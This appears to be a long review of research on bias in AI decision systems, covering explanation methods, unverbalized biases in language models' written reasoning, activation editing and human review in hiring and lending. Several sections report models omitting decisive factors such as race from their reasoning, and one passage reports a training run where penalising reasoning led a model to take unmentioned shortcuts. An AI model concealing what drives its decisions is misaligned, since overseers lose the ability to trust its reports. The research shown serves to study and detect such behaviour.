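### Do people notice a proxy when they see one?

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this with 350 people recruited online. Participants saw loan applications from Prosper, a US lending site, and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. They were also shown the prediction of a model biased against women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

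The original data did not include gender, so the researchers assigned one to each applicant in a way that made women less likely to have repaid. In one version of the experiment, the model and the participants received each applicant's gender. In the other, they received the applicant's university instead, and some of the universities were women's colleges. Each participant first judged five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time.

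The charts made people more likely to notice that the model was unfair when gender was visible. When university replaced gender, the charts had no significant effect on how fair people thought the model was.

In both versions, participants who saw the charts approved fewer women than participants who saw only the predictions, and the ratio of women's approvals to men's fell. Even people who had a better chance of noticing the bias followed it more in their decisions. Their written comments suggest why this happened with universities. One participant, whose chart showed a low weight for an applicant's women's college, wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". The participant seems to have supplied a respectable reason for the low weight.

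The charts also made people's judgements more accurate by the study's measure. But following the model's bias could itself raise that accuracy, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often.

After the first ten applications, the researchers told participants that the model approved women at less than 80% of the rate for men, a common threshold for possible discrimination in US law. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges were associated with women. In that version, these disclosures led people who saw the charts to make fairer decisions. Without the charts, learning about both the bias and the colleges made people rate the model as less fair and made their judgements less accurate, but did not significantly change the ratio of women's approvals to men's.

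People who had both explanations and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. The disclosures seem mostly to have undone the harm from the explanatory charts.

Goyal and colleagues studied online workers rather than loan officers, who may know more about proxies in lending. They also counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model, which could make participants seem more willing to follow it than they were. In every condition, participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's predictions. People who review biased advice can therefore correct some of it, even if explanations make them correct less.

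### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

A proxy is one kind of unintended shortcut. Image models can also learn spurious cues, details that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. If one hospital treats most of the patients with a disease and stamps its name on every X-ray, a model can learn to predict the disease from the stamp.

Researchers often show that explanations can find such cues by testing them on a cue they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the person checking the model does not know the cue. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. A model counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other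 images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In the comparison models, this happened less than 10% of the time.

The team tested four feature attribution methods, which produce heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most. They measured how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For models that relied on the tag in hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they could find a visible cue, but none reliably found the blurred background.

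The heatmaps also raised false alarms. On the hand X-rays, they scored between 0.46 and 0.61 even for models that did not rely on the tag. On the dog photographs, one method scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that did not. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model relied on the tag.

The harder test used images without the cue, which may be all an unsuspecting engineer has. The heatmaps for the two kinds of model differed, sometimes a lot, but didn't show what was wrong, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray.

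Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For the classifier that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among people who saw any of three kinds of explanation but had no warning about possible cues. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model.

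Among the groups that received a warning, only the one shown results from a concept-based method had a median below 3; its median was 2. This method measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as "striped pattern", and it worked because somebody already knew which concept to test for.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence that a model relies on a cue even when people cannot see it. For each of three cues, they used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on models it had not seen. The classifier was right 72–83% of the time with heatmaps and 80–89% with a method that lists the most influential training examples,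 compared with 50% for guessing.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often cannot perceive the relevant patterns. Their classifier could detect them, but it learned from dozens of models already known to rely on the cue, so an auditor would have to know the cue already to build one. A classifier that worked for unknown cues in large models would be much more useful, but this experiment does not provide one.

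### What attribution scores can't establish

The heatmaps might have failed because the methods were poor, in which case better ones could solve the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a large family of methods there is a deeper limit. It applies to every method with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method:

- Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the model's score for this person and its average score.
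- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own.

Completeness makes attribution compare an applicant with the average applicant, but someone checking for bias usually wants to know what would happen if one detail about that applicant changed. Suppose a model scores applicants only by their distance from the office, and the average score is 30%. If an applicant who lives 10 km away also scores 30%, completeness requires distance to get a credit of zero. The credit is zero whether the model gives the same score to everyone between 5 and 15 km or its score drops sharply at 11 km.

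The theorem considers anyone who uses only the attribution to decide between two possibilities, such as whether a model responds to small changes in a feature or ignores them. Specificity is the chance of correctly saying that it ignores them, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly saying that it responds. Both refer to the worst case among the models that the person is trying to tell apart. The result is

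$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but have exactly the same attribution. It requires a type of model flexible enough to include both, as neural networks generally are.

The theorem does not always apply to simple models. For a linear model, most attribution methods describe the effect of each feature correctly. Goyal and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear model whose weights they could plot directly, so inaccurate charts can't be why people missed the proxy. People saw the correct effect of university but did not connect university with gender.

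A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how often the methods fail in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then checked the attributions against what happened when they changed each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only small changes around one example sometimes did much better on tabular data but were also close to guessing on images.

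The alternative they suggest is to change the feature and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than some known rate $L$, and the tester tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the original, the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and the test never reports an effect where there is none. With $L=1$, an effect of 0.01 and changes of up to 0.05, five tries give a 92% chance of detection for one feature. The cost grows very quickly when features have to change together: for ten features, the team puts it at about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%.

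Tan and colleagues did much the same with resumes, changing only the personal details. Their experiment could reveal bias because they chose details associated with particular groups. Changing the postcode in the hiring model would move the score from 38% to 22%, but the tester would still need to know who lives in each postcode.

Explanations can also change when a developer retrains a model on the same data. If two features are closely correlated and about equally useful, small random differences in training can decide which one the model relies on more. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. When one such feature is a proxy for a protected attribute and the other is a legitimate factor, an audit of a single model has about a 50% chance of ranking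 the proxy higher. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

For example, a lender's model might use income and debt-to-income ratio. SHAP could rank low income as the main reason for refusing a loan after one training run, and a high debt-to-income ratio after another. A rejected borrower would get a different reason even though the lender had changed neither the data nor the method.

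It is less clear how different two features must be before their ranking becomes stable. In two simulations by Caraker and colleagues, the features had a correlation of 0.9 and the same small difference in true effects, but the order flipped 48% of the time in one simulation and never in the other. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the features can't be separated. The average better reflects what the data and training method tend to produce. But a bank's customers are judged by one particular model, and if that model really does rely more on the proxy, an average over other models could hide the problem.

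Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations based only on a model's inputs and outputs cannot certify that the model applies the same criteria to every group. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### When explanations help

Explanations are much more useful when someone already suspects a particular cue and can see it. In the hiring example, an employer who knows that postcode is closely tied to group can use the +8 and −8 to find out how much the model depends on postcode. For image models, Adebayo and colleagues advise testing pictures that contain the suspected cue and requesting an explanation for the class the cue is thought to predict.

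Developers can then use what they find to correct the model. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that labelled people in photographs as male or female. The study used 1,830 photographs, split equally between the two genders. Heatmaps showed that the original model often relied on the background, which could include objects associated with men or women.

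The team compared two ways of correcting this and also combined them. The first adds copies of training pictures that keep the person and label but distort the background, so the background predicts the label less reliably. The second penalizes the model during training whenever changes to background pixels would affect its prediction.

Before correction, 74% of the importance in the heatmaps fell on the background. The best combined version reduced this to 49%. Accuracy usually fell too, from 74.6% to as low as 62.9%, although one version that used distorted copies raised it to 75.4%.

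The evidence for greater fairness is weaker. Women made up 53.8% of the original model's errors and 52.0% of the errors in one of the more balanced versions. With only 257 test pictures, the difference is a few people at most. The more balanced version also made about a third more errors overall, so it was worse for both men and women.

Satriani and colleagues simulated the human feedback with outlines of each person that were already in the dataset. Real users would have to notice the problem and mark the irrelevant areas themselves. The outlines also included clothes, so clothing still counted as a legitimate clue to gender, and a model could stop relying on the kitchen behind a woman but still rely on her dress.

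## Do a language model's written reasons reveal its biases?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Because it is in plain English, it seems easier to check than a list of feature credits. But the reasoning is also an output of the model, and it may omit factors that affected the decision. For example, a model could refuse a loan because of the applicant's religion without mentioning religion in its reasoning. An unverbalized bias is a factor that measurably changes a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites in its written reasoning.

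Researchers look for such factors with a paired test, in which they run the model on two versions of an application that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's name. A single changed decision proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. But if the decision changes in one direction much more often than in the other across hundreds of pairs, the attribute probably affected the decisions. The researchers can then check whether the model's written reasoning for those decisions mentions the attribute.

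### Models that look fair in simple tests

Earlier paired tests on resumes had found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most race and gender bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this held in conditions closer to real hiring. Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns on real information technology resumes to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, then had models decide whether to interview each one. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a basic reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and the main results average over all four.

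In the simple version of the test, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Across all settings, the gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with some individual instructions. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern, favouring women, but were generally smaller.

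The commercial models showed these gaps when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) So an employer who tests a model with one prompt can't assume the result will hold after someone adds a sentence to that prompt.

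Karvonen and Marks also tested the models on anonymised resumes that listed membership of a college alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. Even without names, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so a college could work as a proxy, much as hobbies and languages did in Tan and colleagues' resumes. But colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so this test alone cannot show that the models were responding to race.

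Where the models had significant race or gender gaps, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's built-in reasoning in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender for 63 resumes, and they found no acknowledgment of this in the reasoning for any of them. With only 63 cases, the true rate of acknowledgment could still be as high as about 5%, but a reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the bias.

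### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in which these numbers can move. For example, moving them one way makes the model treat a candidate as more likely to be female, and moving them the opposite way makes it treat the candidate as more likely to be male.

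To find the direction for race, the researchers ran each model on short invented scenarios about Black and White people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives the direction. They rescaled it so that activations that always vary a lot would not dominate, then shortened it to length 1 to get a vector $u$. They also calculated $b$, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. When the model later reads a resume, the method replaces each activation vector $v$ with

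$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along $u$. Suppose the average position is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, so $b$ is 4. A resume at 6 moves down to 4, and a resume at 2 moves up to 4. They now look the same along this direction, while everything at right angles to it stays as it was. The researchers did this for both race and gender, in every layer and at every token.

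In the four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked on the college resumes, even though the directions came from unrelated scenarios that never used those colleges as cues. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to race in that test, although the edit could also have removed other information they associate with race.

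The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder version, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of to the midpoint, made the Gemma 3 models stop giving valid answers. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

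A company that uses someone else's model through a website or paid service can't edit the model's activations, so this remedy is mainly for developers and users of open models. Someone must also choose in advance which attribute to edit for. Karvonen and Marks edited only for race (Black versus White) and gender (male versus female), and those edits would not necessarily affect a bias about age, religion or disability.

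### Searching for factors that nobody listed

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of which factors to test. They gave models three tasks: screening resumes for a job, approving loans and admitting students to a university. For each task, software sorted the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picked three from each. A language model read these 30 applications and, without seeing the tested model's answers, proposed factors that might sway a biased person.

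For each factor, another language model wrote two versions of every application, one with more of the factor and one with less. A third model checked whether the two versions differed in other ways. This check removed 42% of the candidate factors, leaving 90 for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

The statistical test, called McNemar's test, ignores pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If $n_+$ is the number of pairs in which the model accepted only the version with more of the factor, and $n_-$ is the number in which it accepted only the other version, the usual form of the test is

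$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_+-n_-)^2}{n_++n_-}$$

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs and its decision changes in 100 of them, 65 toward acceptance and 35 toward rejection. The factor has raised the acceptance rate by 3 percentage points, and $\chi^2$ is 9. A factor with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.3% of the time.

That would normally count as strong evidence, but someone who tests 80 factors that have no effect at the usual 5% level should expect about four false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the 5% by the number of factors tested. With 80 factors, each one has to reach the 0.06% level, so the 3-point effect in the example would not count. This makes false alarms rare, but the method also misses many small effects. To save money, they started with about 200 pairs per factor and added more in stages, stopping early when the evidence was strong or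 a clear result had become very unlikely.

A factor also had to be largely missing from the written reasoning. The researchers excluded it if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, or in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Repeating a detail from the application did not count as citing it. A language model made these judgements and agreed with human reviewers on 84 of 100 examples. Its more common mistake was to count a factor as cited when it wasn't, so the method probably missed some unverbalized biases. Most factors were cited either very often or hardly at all, so the exact threshold does not matter much.

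To test the method, the researchers instructed one model to discriminate on 20 factors, in both directions, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

One of the biases found on the loan task concerned religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants with a majority religion, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the other.

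In another pair of applications, the applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Each response sounds reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who saw only one could easily accept it.

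Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic change in decisions that an attribute causes, and leave it to others to judge whether the change is unfair. Some of the factors may be legitimate, since fluent Spanish could be useful in many jobs, but it's harder to see why a formal writing style should help someone get a loan.

### Results across seven models

The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The table shows how many had at least one unverbalized bias in favour of women or of a racial, ethnic or religious minority.

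| Task | Favoured women | Favoured minorities | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 points |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1.5–6.0 points |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 points |

No unverbalized bias favoured men or a majority group. The method also found factors that a standard audit for race and gender would have missed. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who knew Spanish by 4.0 points. In loan decisions, the two Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured applications written in good English, and the Gemma models also favoured a formal tone.

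These effects are small, and their size depends partly on how the software words the variants. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new variants three times for Gemma 3 12B, the advantage for women in one hiring test was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 percentage points. The direction of the effect stayed the same for all nine factors in this check. An effect of 3 percentage points would change about 30 decisions per 1,000 applications. That matters if many employers use the same model, but it is too small to notice by reading a few cases.

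The written reasoning did reveal most of what influenced the models. In a comparison of two models on the loan task, about 97% of the factors with a significant effect were cited often enough for the researchers to exclude them. Some cited factors also had much larger effects than the uncited ones. In one hiring test, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and location appeared in the reasoning every time the decision changed. In another, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points and was cited in 79% of responses, yet it was hardly ever cited in loan decisions. So a reviewer can learn a lot from a model's reasoning but can't treat a factor's absence from it as evidence that the factor had no effect.

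A model with no unverbalized biases can still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in admissions, largely because its written reasons mentioned demographics so openly that the researchers excluded most of the relevant factors. It sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, for example because it "adds diversity value". On loans, it sometimes noted the same kind of information but called it irrelevant. Even when a model states that race played no part, a paired test is needed to confirm it.

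### Could training make the reasoning more complete?

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering give more complete reasoning. They compared QwQ-32B, which had such training, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model built from the same pretrained model. Each had three unverbalized biases on the loan task, and they cited almost the same share of significant factors, 97.0% for QwQ-32B and 97.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In an earlier study by Chua and Evans (2025), however, reasoning models acknowledged the influence of planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. A planted hint, such as a note that a professor favours one answer, is probably easier for a model to report than a slight preference for certain names.

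Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Neither run involved discrimination, but a developer who penalised every mention of race might likewise remove the mentions without removing the bias.

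Researchers are also developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough for Anthropic to use as its main line of defence. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which may increase the need for such tools.

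### Why do studies disagree about who benefits?

Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black candidates and women, as did Arcuschin and colleagues. The studies are not fully independent, because the second study's hiring task used resumes from the first. But its loan and admissions tasks used new data and showed bias in the same direction.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that resume retrieval models favoured white-associated names. These models turn a job description and each resume into lists of numbers and rank the resumes by similarity, much as CLIP matches captions to pictures. In Tan and colleagues' tests with resumes from Singapore, Chinese men did best. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found very little average difference in scores between European male, European female and Arabic male names when Gemini 2.0 Flash scored freelancers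 in French. But the model weighted skills and experience somewhat differently depending on the group, which an average can hide.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, ran language models on about 10,000 real applications with names and other personal details removed. GPT-4o gave a score at or above the median to 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of White candidates and 65.9% of Black candidates. But in Karvonen and Marks's test with Meta's details, GPT-4o favoured Black candidates over White ones.

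Both results can be correct. The paired test compares identical resumes with different names, so it measures the effect of the name. The comparison of real applicants leaves out names, which gives the model less chance to favour anyone by name, but it includes every other difference between the groups' resumes, such as education and past employers. A model could therefore prefer a Black candidate to an identical White one and still select fewer Black applicants overall. An independent test would be useful, because the real-applicant study comes from Eightfold, which sells hiring software and reported that its own product was fairer on race than every language model it tested.

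The type of model could explain the contrast with the retrieval study. During post-training, developers teach chatbots to avoid harmful stereotypes, whereas models built for retrieval usually get little or no such training. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that post-training may overcorrect, so that a model trained to avoid harming disadvantaged groups ends up favouring them. This would fit the similar results across models from several companies, but the researchers present it only as a hypothesis.

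The prompts are a less likely explanation. Karvonen and Marks always told the models not to discriminate, which might have pushed them towards minority candidates. But Arcuschin and colleagues found bias in the same direction in admissions, using a prompt without that instruction. Karvonen and Marks also removed every phrase about diversity from Meta's description of its culture, and the gaps stayed about the same.

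The type of job could matter too. Arcuschin and colleagues used a hiring task for software engineering, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same models would favour women for nursing jobs. If the models favoured men there, the pattern would look more like a preference for whichever group is rarer in a job than a general preference for women.

### Where do the preferences come from?

A model must have learned from its training data that Morehouse is a historically Black college, but it's much less clear where it learned to prefer candidates who went there. In a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), resumes with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks from US employers than identical ones with Black-sounding names. A model that copied those employers would favour White candidates, so the retrieval results look more like inherited bias than the chatbot results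 do. But web text isn't a record of hiring decisions, and it includes a lot of writing in favour of diversity at work, so pretraining alone could conceivably produce either preference.

The cleanest test would compare a model before and after post-training. Comparing the two Qwen models only approximates this, because they share a pretrained model but both had further training. Both favoured minority applicants for loans, while only QwQ-32B favoured women and only the ordinary chat model favoured formal writing. The later training might have changed which biases appeared. The differences could also be chance, because when the researchers repeated the loan test five times on another model, only two runs showed a bias in favour of ethnic minorities.

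Karvonen and Marks's internal edits show that a model's representation of race affects its decisions, but they don't show which stage of training created the link. Neither study of chatbots measured how the training data describes Black and White job candidates, the way Girrbach and colleagues did for gender and occupations in LAION-400M. Without such counts, or a comparison with the model before post-training, we can't use the preference for Black candidates, or its absence in other tests, to judge how much bias the training data contained.

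## Does human review correct a biased model?

Feature attributions and a model's written reasoning may not reveal its bias, so employers and regulators often add human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review.

Human review can remove a bias only if the reviewer does not share it, notices the pattern in the model's outputs, recognises that it is unfair, and has the authority and time to change decisions. Even then, the reviewer may be hindered by automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

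### A pattern that no single file shows

Suppose a model accepts 38 of 100 applicants from group A and 22 of 100 equally qualified applicants from group B. At group A's rate, 16 more people from group B would have been accepted, but nothing in the 78 rejected files shows which 16. Most applicants have some weakness, so a reviewer can find a plausible reason for each rejection. Looking at a few more files doesn't help much, because if the reviewer sees ten from each group, there is about a 29% chance that group B has at least as many acceptances as group A.

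People can also miss a much stronger pattern. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people to play a hiring manager and repeatedly choose between two candidates. For 20 of these choices, participants had advice from what they believed was an AI assistant. Fourteen of the 20 pairs had a man and a woman with broadly similar qualifications, and the assistant favoured the same gender in all 14. An assistant equally likely to favour either gender would do this about once in every 8,000 sets of 14 pairs.

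Participants followed the advice about 70% of the time when the candidates were comparable. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool, only 8 of 294 mentioned any systematic bias. The question was optional, so others may have noticed bias without reporting it, but an employer relying on their reports would have heard from fewer than 3% of them.

### Professionals who knew the system could discriminate

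Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested what happens when reviewers don't have to discover the bias themselves. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

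The team first had members of the public complete two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. The team then trained models to predict how well each person would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

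Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. Of the professionals, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The screen showed a grade for every characteristic, so a reviewer with the generic model might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The team also told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

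The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Neither model had much influence on any single choice. When a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the advice changed the overall pattern of choices. Without advice, the professionals favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants.

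Changing the model therefore did more for gender equality than having a professional review its advice. But the fair model did not remove nationality bias, which came from the reviewers. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. These preferences influenced choices about as much with a fair or generic model as with no model at all.

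The participants had a reason to accept the generic model's advice, since most would have earned more by following either model every time. A reviewer at a real bank may face the same conflict between accuracy and equal treatment. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

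The experiment was more realistic than most because it used people from the relevant professions and real money. But adding numbers is a poor substitute for a job, and a wrong choice cost a participant a few euros at most. Participants also didn't have to face rejected applicants, questions from colleagues or discrimination claims.

### Screening applicants in four minutes

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people would follow racially biased advice when screening resumes. They recruited 528 US participants online, and each screened candidates for four vacancies drawn from 16 occupations, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview. Two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The researchers added a fifth, unqualified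 man to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Names and affiliations, such as a post in the Asian Student Union, indicated race.

The first vacancy had no AI recommendations. For the others, the researchers simulated an AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They based the moderate level of bias on three real resume retrieval models, and also tested the reverse, with the AI favouring non-White candidates. The severely biased AI recommended candidates of only one race.

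After excluding trials with errors, the team analysed 1,526 decisions. Because participants had to pick three people, they nearly always chose more candidates of one race than the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates, and the estimated chance that a participant did so.

| AI advice | AI, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
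|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately pro-non-White | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely pro-non-White | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With moderate bias, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's recommendations. They resisted severe bias a little, but for high-paid jobs they still favoured the same race as the AI about 90% of the time. Some smaller shifts, such as the one from 41.4% to 22.7%, were not statistically significant, but every comparison between severely biased advice and neutral or no advice was significant.

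The four serious candidates were equally good, so a participant could reasonably have used the AI's advice to break a tie. But an employer whose staff break every tie in the same direction will discriminate over hundreds of hires, even if each choice is defensible. The candidates' equal quality may also explain why participants followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals did. Applicants in the European experiment differed visibly in education, income and other respects, so reviewers had other grounds for choosing.

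Distrusting the advice gave people only limited protection from its bias. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, advice severely biased towards non-White candidates still cut the chance of favouring White candidates for high-paid jobs by 44.6 percentage points, compared with no advice. Hiring experience did not help to predict people's choices.

Taking an implicit association test before screening resumes may have reduced stereotyping. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures linked to race and social status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which makes the result sound firmer than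 it is, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect also depended on the type of job rather than on the AI's advice, so it does not show that the test helped people resist a biased AI.

The time limit was realistic, since recruiters often spend about a minute on a resume. But most participants were not recruiters, ChatGPT wrote the resumes, and participants would not have to work with the person they chose.

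### Expert judgement under time pressure

Reviewers often have many cases and little time for each. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) studied time pressure with 28 pathology experts. The experiment did not concern discrimination, but it compared the experts' own judgments with their judgments after seeing an AI's answer.

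The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The team counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests.

The AI reduced the average error. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In 29 others, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. The 7% includes many estimates where the AI was right, so the rate at which experts followed wrong advice must be higher.

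The time limit did not make these reversals more common. There were 19 with it and 19 without. It did seem to make them worse, with the average error in these cases rising from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. The team also measured reliance on the AI as

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

where $I$ is the expert's first estimate, $A$ is the AI's and $F$ is the final one. An expert who starts at 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 without the time limit to 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant change.

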